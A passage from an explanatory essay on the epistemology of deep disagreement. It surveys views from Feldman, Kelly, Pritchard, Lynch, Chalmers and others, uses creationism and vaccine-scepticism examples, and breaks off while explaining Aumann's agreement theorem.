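Feldman considers three defences of Fogelin's view. The first is that people might have evidence they can't share, such as a private experience. Feldman answers that they can still report having it, and that the report carries much the same weight. The second is that two people might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Feldman replies that they can then argue about what the evidence supports, and if they decide that both conclusions are reasonable, it is hard to say what either still denies. The third is that framework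 propositions might be beyond rational assessment. Feldman doubts this because people do change their minds about them in response to arguments. He adds that anyone who thought all frameworks equally legitimate would have no grounds for calling their own correct, so they should suspend judgement too.

His answer about private evidence is the least convincing. If Henry says he feels God's presence when he reads his book, Richard learns that Henry has a certain feeling, but Henry thinks he himself has learned much more than that.

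Henderson objects that Feldman makes resolution too easy. Suppose Henry and Richard both suspend judgement as soon as they find out that they disagree. By Feldman's standard, they have resolved their disagreement before either has offered an argument, and it would still count as resolved if they then argued without making any progress. They would agree only that the Earth is either old or not. Henderson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi between the agreement people start an inquiry from, after setting aside what they dispute, and the agreement they reach by inquiring. She calls an argument productive if it gives the parties more relevant common ground, and she thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can do that.

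Feldman said that suspending judgement can be progress, since people may learn that their earlier view rested on a principle they can't support. Henderson accepts this but points out that people often hope for an agreement they can act on. A school board, for example, still has to choose a textbook even if it has suspended judgement about the age of the Earth.

So Feldman offers resolution in the sense that each party ends up with the attitude reason requires. He doesn't show that Henry and Richard should suspend judgement. In the baseball case, both people trusted both encyclopedias, but Henry doesn't trust Richard's geologists. If the geologists' evidence is as good as Richard thinks, Henry ought to accept that the Earth is old once he has examined that evidence. But Henry will say that his own evidence is better, and Feldman's definition won't persuade him otherwise.

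### Treating disagreement as evidence

Feldman has another reason to expect people to change their views. As Henderson explains, Feldman thinks that if a peer who shares your evidence disbelieves something you believe, the peer's disbelief is evidence against your belief. It may leave your total evidence balanced, in which case you should suspend judgement. But if your original evidence was very strong, you may still be right to keep your belief.

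Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the *equal weight view* of peers that Croce sets out. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Like Danny and Janice, neither has any reason to blame the other for the mistake, so both should become much less confident.

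Thomas Kelly disagrees. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2006) begins with controversies that are harder to check than a bill, such as how far Harry Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union when he decided to drop the atomic bomb. Kelly later defended what he calls the *total evidence view*. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. Ann judges it correctly and has a credence of 0.2, while Ben misjudges it and has 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and Ann's correct judgement gets no more weight than Ben's mistake. On Kelly's view, the original evidence still counts after they compare opinions. The two opinions roughly cancel out, but the evidence still supports 0.2, so both should end up below 0.5 and Ben has further to move.

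This advice is hard to apply because Ann and Ben both believe they have read the evidence correctly, so each may expect the other to make most of the adjustment. Kelly can reply that a rule may be correct even if people can't always tell whether they are following it. He can also object to the averaging his opponents recommend. If Ann and Ben had both misread the same evidence, and had credences of 0.7 and 0.9, averaging would give them 0.8. It would be strange if that became a reasonable credence just because they had met.

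Henry and Richard, however, probably aren't peers. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* says that in unequal cases, belief should follow whoever is better placed. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about those questions, so even before abortion comes up, she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to revise her view. Henry and Richard are in the same position, since they also disagree about fossils, the Flood and the honesty of scientists.

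Jonathan Matheson thinks the view can still apply to some deep disagreements. On his account, it applies when your evidence as a whole suggests that the other person is about as likely to be right as you are. Learning that someone has different basic principles doesn't by itself show that they are less likely to be right. If you have no independent reason to rate yourself higher, you should both suspend judgement and so end up agreeing.

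But the equal weight view is itself an epistemic principle, and someone could reject it. *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements* (Popa, 2022) quotes one of Matheson's own examples, the principle that you have some justification for believing any answer from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock replies to yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts that principle could ask the ball whether to give weight to his critics. Matheson can answer that if the equal weight view is true, it determines what this person should believe whether or not he accepts it.

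That answer may be correct, but again it gives only the attitude that reason requires. It wouldn't persuade Henry, who has his own reasons to think Richard is badly placed to judge. And if the answer did apply to them, Richard would have to suspend judgement about the age of the Earth as well. Most readers will take that as a sign that the two aren't peers on this question. A fairer test would be to compare how well the methods they trust have done on questions both men can check.

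### Changing the beliefs around a hinge

Pritchard agrees with the pessimists that nobody rationally evaluates a hinge commitment directly, and that people don't give one up when they notice they have no grounds for it. But he thinks these commitments still change, and that reasons help change them.

Pritchard's explanation is that all our particular hinges express one general commitment that everyone has, which he calls the *über hinge commitment*. It is the commitment that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in our beliefs. The particular certainties it produces depend on a person's other beliefs. An English speaker is certain that she is speaking English and a Chinese speaker that he is speaking Chinese, but they don't disagree. Most of us are certain that we have never been to the moon. If space travel became routine, people might have to think about whether they had been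 there, as Pritchard has to think about whether he ever went to Norwich as a child.

So to change someone's hinge, you would try to change the beliefs around it. Pritchard calls this approaching the disagreement "side-on". You use beliefs and hinges you both have to argue about other things. As the person's wider beliefs change, their hinges may gradually change too. The same could happen to you, and Pritchard thinks people are more open to changing their minds this way than when someone attacks their deepest commitments directly.

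He also expects people who disagree to share common ground because, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, he argues that we can make sense of other people only if we take most of their beliefs to be true. If somebody's certainties were nothing like ours, we couldn't understand him well enough to disagree with him. People's religious and political hinges can really differ, but only if they share many other hinges.

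Michael Wee, in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, objects that Pritchard assumes everyone reasons in much the same way from different starting points. If that were so, flat-earthers would mainly lack information, such as facts about eclipses and satellite navigation. But Lee McIntyre, who talked to flat-earthers, found that they relied heavily on what they could observe for themselves, and concluded that they "weren't reasoning about evidence in a scientific way". New information may not persuade someone who doesn't weigh it as you expect. Pritchard could reply that he needs only some overlap in how people reason, and that flat-earthers do trust observation.

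The general commitment has too little content to help much here. Henry expresses it by trusting his book, and Richard by trusting laboratories. It guarantees that they have something in common, but they can't use it to decide anything. The ordinary beliefs they share are more useful.

Resolving these disagreements can also take a lot of work. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* doubts that a young-Earth creationist and a scientist could settle the age of the Earth without going through all the connected questions they disagree about, which they may not have time to do. Pritchard grants that such disputes can be hard, perhaps even impossible in practice, to resolve. He denies only that they are irresolvable in principle.

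Still, this is probably Richard's best chance of changing Henry's mind. Henry distrusts radiometric dating because he thinks scientists are deceiving people. Suppose he takes a job with a drilling company and works for some years beside geologists, a few of whom belong to his church. He sees them argue with each other and admit mistakes, and comes to think they are honest. Nobody has attacked his book, but he has dropped one of the beliefs that protected it, and for good reasons. In terms of Bayes' rule, he no longer thinks a laboratory would report enormous ages whatever the truth, so such a report can now change his credence. If this went far enough, he and Richard would agree. But he might instead keep trusting the book and decide that his colleagues are honest but mistaken.

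### Reasons for changing a concept

Godden and Brenner think both Lugg and Feldman have misdescribed what people in a deep disagreement lack. They compare concepts to measures and judgements to measurements. If two people measure a table in centimetres and get different results, they can measure it again. Deep disagreements are more like disputes over which unit to use. Feldman asks what the evidence supports, as if the parties already agreed on how to measure support, but Godden and Brenner think the parties haven't settled that yet.

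They don't conclude that reason is useless. People can have reasons for adopting a concept, though these are seldom proofs. One of their examples comes from the childhood of the philosopher John Wisdom, who thought that 3 × 0 should be 3. If you multiply three things by nothing, he reasoned, you haven't multiplied them, so you still have three. His tutor answered with a pattern:

- 3 × 3 is three threes, or 3 + 3 + 3
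- 3 × 2 is two threes, or 3 + 3
- 3 × 1 is one three
- so 3 × 0 is no threes, which is 0

The boy had a point, since nothing he had learned so far determined how to multiply by zero. The tutor got him to see how one answer fitted the arithmetic he was learning, without using his authority to make the boy give in. Godden and Brenner call this *rational persuasion*. They imagine the Pythagoreans arguing in a similar way over whether the square root of two was a number. Someone who refused to extend the concept of number to include it might have been rigid or unimaginative, but wouldn't have been mistaken about numbers as people then understood them.

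Wee applies the idea to the concept of evidence. Some people doubt that vaccines are safe because they have heard of children who showed signs of autism soon after an injection. A scientist relies on statistics from whole populations, which show no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The sceptic takes the individual cases as her model of what evidence is, and asks what would count as evidence if they don't. She and the scientist still share something, because a good scientist would take such cases seriously if there were no other evidence. Pérez Chico (2025), in *Shared Grounds, Shifting Agreements*, similarly places deep disagreements on the threshold between shared and divergent backgrounds.

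According to Wee, people change a concept like this when events show them that it doesn't serve their needs. A policymaker who thinks of fairness only as equal opportunity might change her mind about quotas after studying past oppression and getting to know some of its victims. A politician who favours quotas might change his mind after meeting people who lost out because of them. Neither can simply decide to adopt a new concept, and the change usually takes time.

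Persuasion of this kind may not be rational. If the parties share no measure, nothing seems to make one choice of measure better than the other, and persuasion could be mere propaganda. Wittgenstein said his own work was in a sense propaganda for one style of thinking. Godden and Brenner reply that "rational" covers more than deduction and induction. The persuasion they describe needn't involve bribery or intimidation, and the person has to see for himself that the new concept suits what he is trying to do. Their account fits the arithmetic lesson. But Wisdom could follow the pattern only because he already knew how to multiply by three, two and one, so the case also supports Lugg's view that people can extend a little common ground into more.

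Henry might be persuaded to change his view of what his book is for. Godden and Brenner suggest that some opponents of evolution are mainly expressing a spiritual commitment, and that they might come to see no conflict between science and their faith. If that were true of Henry, reasons could bring him to agree with Richard about the Earth's age while keeping his religion. But the Henry who thinks scientists have been misleading everyone believes the Earth is literally 6,000 years old, and he will probably hear the suggestion as a request to give in.

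### Choosing methods behind a veil

Michael Lynch accepts that neither side can give the other a non-circular argument for its basic principles. *After the Spade Turns* (Lynch 2016) starts from Wittgenstein's remark that reasons come to an end, like a spade that hits bedrock and turns. Lynch thinks people can then look for practical reasons, and he offers a procedure for finding them.

Lynch adapts his *method game* from John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Lynch's players choose which ways of forming beliefs their society should favour, without knowing what their world will be like, which methods are reliable there, or which ones they will want to use themselves. Lynch thinks self-interested players would favour methods that are "repeatable, adaptable, public, and widespread", as quoted in *Choosing epistemic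 methods* (2013). People can use such methods again and on different problems, others can check the results, and nobody needs a rare gift to use them. Private revelation does badly by this test because a player might never receive any.

The game looks circular too, since players have to use some methods of reasoning to choose. According to *Choosing epistemic methods*, Lynch replies that players aren't ignorant of methods, and the rules let them use the ones they have when they decide which to favour.

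A more serious worry is that the game doesn't bear on the truth. A public, widespread method can still give wrong answers, and a private one could be right. Henry might say that God revealed the age of the Earth to a few people, and that a vote among self-interested strangers has no bearing on how old it is. Lynch doesn't have to deny this, because he claims that the players have practical reason to commit to certain principles, not that the game proves them true.

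The game therefore doesn't resolve the dispute about the age of the Earth in any of the usual senses, but it could bring agreement on what to do. Henry has a reason to take part because there are many holy books, and behind the veil he doesn't know whether his neighbours will follow his or another. If schools may teach whatever a holy book says, his children may have to learn a creation story that he considers false. He might prefer schools to rely on methods that no religion controls, and go on believing what he likes at home.

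### Going to look

Popa gives argument a smaller role than the other optimists do. Suppose Cain thinks Seth should get a promotion and Abel thinks he shouldn't. Cain argues that anyone who meets the criteria should get one, and that Seth meets them. If Abel accepts all of this, Popa says, the two never really disagreed. Abel had forgotten that Seth met the criteria, and Cain reminded him. If Abel rejects part of it, they now have two disagreements instead of one, and the same thing will happen with Cain's next argument. Popa concludes that all real disagreements are deep and that argument alone never resolves them.

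This seems to depend on a narrow use of "disagree". A student can accept every axiom of geometry and still deny a theorem until she sees the proof. It would be odd to say that she had agreed with her teacher all along. Popa could also call this reminding, as Plato did when he described Socrates leading a slave boy to work out how to double a square. But then whether argument resolves disagreements depends largely on what we count as a disagreement.

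His positive proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose Cain and Abel are at a house-warming party, arguing about whether the living room has a fireplace. Cain knows the previous owner and says that houses in this style always have one. Abel watched the builders at work and has asked the current owner. They could argue indefinitely, but the sensible thing is to go into the living room together and look. They don't need to agree on a principle that explains why looking settles the matter, or even on what makes a hole in a wall a fireplace, as long as both recognise one when they see it. When people can't observe the disputed fact, argument may help them restate the dispute in terms of something they can observe.

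Popa admits that this won't always work. The parties might stand in front of the hole and still disagree about whether it is a fireplace. Some religious, moral and political disputes may also be "fact-free", with nothing for the parties to go and see. Even where there are facts, a shared experience may settle less than people want. The Jesuit mathematicians whom Bellarmine consulted largely confirmed what Galileo had reported seeing. This settled whether Jupiter had moons, but not whether the Earth moved, because they couldn't see that through a telescope.

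Henry and Richard can't observe the distant past, but they could restate their question. In some lakes, a light layer and a dark layer of sediment settle every year, and cores from Lake Suigetsu in Japan contain tens of thousands of these pairs. Richard could ask whether such a core has more than 6,000 pairs, and the two could count them together. Henry might then say that several pairs formed each year in the past, perhaps during the Flood. A trap on the lake bed could show them how many pairs form in a year now, but not how many formed before anyone was there to watch. They would agree on what the core contains and how fast pairs form today, and both would know that they still disagree about whether the past worked like the present.

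## The case that much of the conflict is misunderstanding

On the third view of these disputes, many arguments that look like clashes of standards are partly about words, or depend on assumptions that one side never thought to explain. By the time Henry and Richard have counted the layers in a lake core, they know exactly what they disagree about. Most people who argue give up before that point, while each still misunderstands what the other means, and then blame the other person's standards.

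The modest form of this view is that we should rule out misunderstanding before deciding that someone's standards differ from ours. Shields goes further in *On the Pragmatics of Deep Disagreement* and, like Godden and Brenner, traces deep disagreements themselves to differences in concepts. But people with different concepts can still understand each other, as a Canadian who thinks in kilometres can understand an American who thinks in miles.

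### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is about words. He begins with an old puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves too, always facing him from the opposite side. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends what you mean. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he is north, then east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of ever being behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

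A dispute is wholly verbal if people argue only because they disagree about what a word means, and partly verbal if they also disagree about something else. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. Two people might argue about whether "the man went round the squirrel" is true only because they mean different things by "went round". Another two might agree that he went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

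Teachers often tell people to define their terms before they argue, but people can use a word well without being able to define it. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and a biologist could agree about everything inside a whale, and neither might have a neat definition of "fish". Chalmers's test, the *method of elimination*, doesn't need definitions:

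1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, it probably was.

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word and see whether the two sides still disagree about part of the original question. Roughly, a remaining disagreement is part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original one too. If people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer and we ban the word "murderer", they will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If we ban "planet" from the argument about Pluto, it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself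 that the two sides still disagree about.

When each side does offer a definition, Chalmers has a shortcut, which is to give each definition its own term. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it rests on good evidence that the person has. Others hold that it is justified if the person formed it by a method that tends to lead to the truth. Chalmers would call these justified-1 and justified-2. Suppose a student believes a textbook that all her teachers recommend but that is full of mistakes. If both groups agree that her beliefs are justified-1 and not justified-2, they may have nothing left to dispute except which definition the word "justified" should have. Some of the philosophers who argue over whether Henry is justified may be in the same position.

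### "There's no evidence for that"

The test is especially useful for the word "evidence". Suppose Tom has heard about children who first showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination. He says there is evidence that the vaccine causes autism, and Ruth, an epidemiologist, says there is none. Ruth later has the same argument, in the same words, with Carl. She asks both men to stop saying "evidence" or "proof" and to tell her what they think of four sentences.

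| Sentence | Ruth | Tom | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some children first showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination. | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| We would hear about as many of these cases if the vaccine were harmless. | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| If vaccinated and unvaccinated children develop autism equally often, the vaccine probably doesn't cause it. | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
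| Parents should have their children vaccinated. | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

Ruth and Tom's dispute disappears once we distinguish what each meant by "evidence". Tom meant any report that gives researchers a reason to investigate, while Ruth meant a result that still makes the claim more likely after they have investigated. Both know that children get the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism tend to appear, so some cases will follow an injection by coincidence. They probably have similar credences that the vaccine causes autism.

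Carl really disagrees with Ruth about the third sentence. If he accepted that sentence and doubted only the published figures, they would be arguing about whether researchers are honest. But he rejects it even if the figures are perfect. Like the sceptic in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, he reasons that the vaccine might harm particular children without changing the overall rate. Ruth points out that it would then have to protect about as many children as it harmed. Carl finds this easier to believe than the parents being wrong about what they saw. He and Ruth differ over how much the statistics should count against individual cases, which is a difference in epistemic standards.

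Wee, who describes the sceptic, doesn't think every argument over individual cases goes this deep. Two medical researchers might disagree about whether doctors rely too much on trials and too little on clinical judgement. They would still count both as evidence, and argue over how much weight each deserves. Wee sees signs of a deeper clash when a person rules out a kind of evidence altogether, or when the disagreement spreads to other subjects. But he allows that a vaccine sceptic may accept ordinary statistics about other technology. If Carl trusts them about seat belts, Ruth can ask him why vaccines are different.

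The test gets harder to use as the dispute gets more basic. Suppose Carl says that people ought to believe the parents, and Ruth says they ought to believe the figures. If they ban "ought", then "should", then "reasonable", they soon have no words left for stating their disagreement. That could mean they never really disagreed, but Chalmers thinks it could also mean they have reached what he calls a *bedrock dispute*, a real disagreement that nobody can restate in more basic terms. His examples include disputes about what is morally right and about whether mice are conscious. People may still be able to argue about such questions. Chalmers thinks bedrock disputes are rare, but that some disputes about justification come down to what people ought to believe.

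So when people run out of words, they can't tell from the test alone whether they have reached bedrock or had a verbal dispute all along. This is a serious limitation for disputes about standards, since standards are largely about what we ought to believe. Ruth and Carl can get around it by comparing what they expect to happen, since people whose dispute is only verbal should expect the same things. If the health service gave the vaccine a year later, Carl would expect some children to show their first signs of autism a year later too, and Ruth wouldn't.

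### Arguing about how to use a word

Once Ruth and Tom agree about the vaccine, they may still argue about the word "evidence". Suppose they are writing a leaflet for parents. Ruth wants it to say that there is no evidence of a link with autism, because she worries that parents will refuse the vaccine if the leaflet mentions "some evidence". Tom worries that parents who have heard about the cases will think the leaflet denies them and stop trusting the rest of it. Neither misunderstands the other, and the choice of words could affect how many children get measles.

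The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers use a word in competing ways, and in doing so argue over how people should use it. In one example, which they take from Peter Ludlow, two people may know everything about how fast the racehorse Secretariat ran and how he trained, and still argue about whether he was an athlete. They disagree about which animals deserve a title that people treat as an honour.

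Plunkett and Sundell think that people can have a real and important disagreement while using a word in different senses. This is an objection to anyone who concludes that a dispute is pointless because it is about words. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, explains why people draw that conclusion. If a philosophical dispute really is merely verbal, the right thing to do seems to be to declare it over.

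Chalmers accepts much of this. He points out that it can matter a lot whether people call an act torture or terrorism, and that a court may have to decide what counts as marriage. He thinks the astronomers arguing about Pluto were arguing about how they *should* use "planet". For him, a dispute is *merely* verbal only if nothing important depends on how people use the word. He would prefer that people in such disputes say openly that they are arguing about usage. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people seldom say so, and that an impatient listener may therefore dismiss an argument that has a point.

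Billon and Vellozzo (2022) defend some long-running disputes in a similar way. Their example is the controversy among philosophers over what it means to say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. They think this was implicitly a dispute about the best way to understand the term "function", that people can settle such disputes, and that settling them improves our theories. If they are right, people who discover that their dispute is about a word may still need to work out how best to understand it.

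People have reason to argue over the word "evidence". A judge has to decide whether to admit evidence, and officials who would ignore a rumour may have to respond to evidence. So Tom may insist on the word because he wants somebody to investigate the cases, even if he doesn't expect an investigation to find anything. If so, Ruth could offer him an investigation without changing her wording.

### What speakers take for granted

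People can also misunderstand each other when they agree about what every word means. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes a conversation as resting on *common ground*, the things the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. If I say my sister is picking me up, I take for granted that I have a sister. You probably won't object, even if you didn't know. Misunderstandings can start when a speaker takes for granted something the listener would reject, and neither notices.

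The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people work out what knowledge they share. They rely on clues such as which groups the other person belongs to and what they have seen together, and they check as they go, with nods, puzzled looks and questions. These methods work best between people who know each other. Suppose Ruth tells Carl that a study found a relative risk of 1, meaning that vaccinated children developed autism as often as other children. Carl doesn't know the term and thinks she means that there is a risk.

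Fogelin worried about people who have too little common ground. Ruth and Carl have a simpler problem, because they misjudge how much they share. A sentence of explanation would fix it, if either of them realised it was needed.

Sometimes a speaker has to explain much more than one term. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses *inferential distance* for the number of steps in an argument between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to show. To see why Ruth gives the individual cases so little weight, Carl needs to know when signs of autism usually appear, how many children get the vaccine at that age, and why parents are more likely to report a case that followed an injection than one that didn't. If she says only that the cases mean nothing, she will sound heartless.

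Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate these distances because humans evolved in small groups, where everyone knew much the same things. His explanation is speculative, but there is experimental evidence that people do underestimate them. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of famous songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, and found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

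A listener may follow every step of an argument and still reject one of them. A speaker who believes in inferential distance can take the idea too far and decide that everyone who disagrees just hasn't followed the argument yet.

*The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements* (Lavorerio, 2021) discusses the biochemist Michael Behe's 1996 argument that some biological systems are *irreducibly complex*, meaning that they stop working if you remove any one part. Behe concluded that such a system couldn't have evolved gradually, since an earlier version with a part missing would have been useless. Lavorerio thinks this key step assumes that evolution adds one part at a time to a system that does the same job throughout. Most biologists don't accept this assumption, because parts can start out doing something else. She points out that Behe and his critics still agree about how to find out where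 species came from, since they both look for the best explanation of the biological evidence.

This looks like a good case for the third view, because the two sides share a method and differ over an assumption. But the dispute continued after critics pointed out the assumption. Behe had already considered indirect routes in his book and argued that they become very unlikely as systems grow more complex. People who make a hidden assumption explicit may find that they disagree about the assumption too.

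### Different concepts behind the same word

Marti, Wu and colleagues found in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) that people often don't notice when they mean different things by a word. If they did, they could sort the problem out quickly. The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each person got one target from a list of ten, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs made up from the other nine. For each pair, they chose which of the two was more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Participants answered each question twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

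People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, but two different people agreed only 50 per cent of the time on average. People answering at random would also agree with each other half the time, but they wouldn't repeat their own answers so reliably.

Marti and colleagues then sorted people into groups who gave similar answers. They used a statistical model that added groups only when doing so explained the answers much better, and they allowed for people sometimes contradicting themselves. To estimate how many groups their sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species turn up only once in a sample, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. People also overestimated how often others would agree with them.

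It isn't clear that all of these are differences in meaning. Someone who thinks a finch is more like a whale than like a penguin may be comparing the animals in an unusual way, and the researchers acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on what people compare. In a second experiment, people rated whether various features applied to each animal or politician. According to Medical Xpress (2023), most people agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting. That seems to be a difference of opinion about Trump rather than two meanings of his name. And people who disagree about penguins in an experiment may still talk about penguins for years without trouble. The finding that people overestimate how far others share their concepts is more important for arguments, because people who make this mistake won't think to check.

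People may differ over clear cases as well as borderline ones, such as a colour between blue and green. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested this with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). They had 253 people adjust the faces one feature at a time, passing them from person to person, to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in the results. The raters disagreed more about whether a face showed good or bad feelings when it was ambiguous, but their ratings of exactly how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

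Two people can agree that a word applies and still differ about how strongly it applies. Ruth and a journalist might both say there is strong evidence that the vaccine is safe, though Ruth would be astonished to learn that it wasn't and the journalist only a little surprised. Chalmers points out that agreement can be merely verbal too. This is probably harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have no reason to ask questions.

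### Opponents who are less extreme than they seem

People also misjudge what their opponents believe. In *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,741 Americans in four studies around the 2020 presidential election. Democrats and Republicans estimated the other party's support for political violence at several times its true level. Participants who saw the true figures became about a third less willing to support violence themselves, and the effect was still present about a month later.

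The study was large and its result was clear, but the participants learned only a fact about their opponents' attitudes to violence. They didn't come to agree about politics, and the researchers didn't ask them about standards of evidence. The result makes it more plausible that people also exaggerate other differences, such as how little their opponents care about facts, but the study didn't measure those.

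Philosophers may have misjudged creationists in a similar way. Lavorerio compares Lynch's account of the dispute over the age of the Earth with a 2014 debate between the creationist Ken Ham and the television science presenter Bill Nye. Nye mostly presented the evidence for evolution, and Ham discussed it and offered other interpretations. If Ham simply ranked the Bible above all other evidence, he should have dismissed the fossils and spent his time defending the Bible, and Nye should have spent his attacking it. Lavorerio thinks Ham would agree that we should look for the best explanation of the fossil record. Ham thinks the best explanation is a young Earth, partly because he distrusts the dating methods.

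So Ham and Nye shared more than Lynch's account suggests. But Lavorerio doesn't conclude that they misunderstood each other. Nye said he had read the Bible twice, and she thinks each man found the other's account absurd even when he considered it fairly. In her view, they had very different ideas about what counts as evidence in this dispute, even if they might agree on general principles.

### Whether to keep the term "deep disagreement"

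Some disputes among philosophers about deep disagreement may themselves be verbal. Melchior argues that philosophers have treated "deep disagreement" like "knowledge", an everyday word. We can test a definition of knowledge against cases that most people would call knowledge. But Fogelin introduced "deep disagreement" as a technical term, so Melchior thinks there is no shared everyday idea for a definition to fit.

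Melchior thinks this explains why philosophers disagree about the standard examples. Fogelin wrote about abortion and quotas, where people on both sides seem to share many moral principles. Later writers preferred the example of creationism. Feldman took deep disagreements to be about deep questions, and said that both sides could suspend judgement. Melchior finds this reasonable for a hard philosophical problem, but very implausible for a dispute between a scientist and a creationist. He proposes that philosophers drop the term "deep disagreement". They could then study disputes over hinges and disputes over epistemic principles separately, and work out a theory of disputes that reason can't resolve.

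Arroyo (2025) replied in the same journal, *Episteme*, with *Folk and Theoretical Concepts of Deep Disagreements*. He found more than 8,000 uses of "deep disagreement" in the Washington Post, and more than 6,500 in books and newspapers from before Fogelin's article. He thinks people usually call a disagreement deep when it divides large groups, concerns something important, lasts a long time and makes people angry. A deep disagreement needn't have all of these features, just as a game needn't have every feature typical of games.

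According to Arroyo, philosophers' theories are attempts to explain the disputes that people already call deep, so the theories needn't compete. He compares them to medical explanations of hearing loss. Some people lose their hearing because of damage to the inner ear or the nerve, and others because something stops sound from reaching the inner ear. Doctors don't have to choose one of these as the true nature of hearing loss. Similarly, some deep disagreements may come from different principles and others from different hinges. Arroyo adds that some may come from bias or incompetence, and none of the philosophers' theories would explain those.

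His figures show that people often use the phrase, but not that it names a particular kind of dispute. A journalist may use "deep" in "deep disagreement" as in "deep regret", just to say that there is a lot of it. The idea that the theories are compatible is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the figures.

If we apply Chalmers's test and ban the term "deep disagreement", Melchior and Arroyo agree that these disputes have several causes, and that philosophers shouldn't expect one theory to cover them all. They still disagree about whether ordinary people had the idea before Fogelin, and about whether one name for the whole group is useful. Arroyo thinks the name reminds philosophers what they are supposed to explain, while Melchior thinks it has mostly confused them. This dispute over the name is a metalinguistic negotiation, and whoever wins, we will still need to ask what causes a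 particular disagreement.

### Where the three views part

People who hold the three views can agree about many cases. Someone who thinks that argument can't resolve a real clash of standards can still accept that Ruth and Tom never had one. The views differ on four questions:

- Must rational people end up agreeing? Lynch's argument suggests that they may not, even if they reason perfectly, because they can start from different principles. Feldman thinks they will at least end up with the same attitude once they have shared all their evidence. Someone who holds the third view can accept either answer, since it is mainly a claim about how often people misunderstand each other.
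- Does more evidence help? It won't if each side interprets it by its own standards, as Carl does. Pritchard expects it to help when it changes the beliefs around a hinge. If the dispute is verbal, more evidence is beside the point until the parties explain what they mean.
- Does understanding bring agreement? The third view depends most on this. If misunderstanding causes much of the conflict, people who clear it up should move closer together. Yet the woman in Kappel's example understood her opponent and kept her view, and researchers have studied forecasters who came to understand each other well and still disagreed.
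- Can standards themselves change? Pessimists expect that if they do, something other than argument will have changed them. Optimists think reasons can play a part, though perhaps slowly, and in some disputes it took the parties years just to find out which standards divided them.

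## Must rational people who share a starting point end up agreeing?

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same credences cannot knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence since. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. The result seems to be a problem for pessimists like Lynch, who think two people can reason perfectly and still reach a deadlock. Whether it is one depends on what "the same credences" has to include.

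### What Aumann proved

According to the theorem, if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in some event are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal.

The prior here gives a probability not just to the disputed claim but to every possible state of the world, including every piece of evidence that either person might come across. In an essay that the economics site Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that having a common prior means believing the same thing given the same information.

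A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a manager emails two employees separately to say that the office will close. Both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she announces it at a meeting they both attend, it becomes common knowledge.

If Ann and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that her credence in a claim is 0.9 and his is 0.4, then at least one of them has made a mistake, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

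The proof relies on a fact about averages. If a third of the children in every class at a school wear glasses, then a third of the children in the school do. Now suppose every child also belongs to one sports team. It can't be true that half of the children on every team wear glasses, because then half of the school would.

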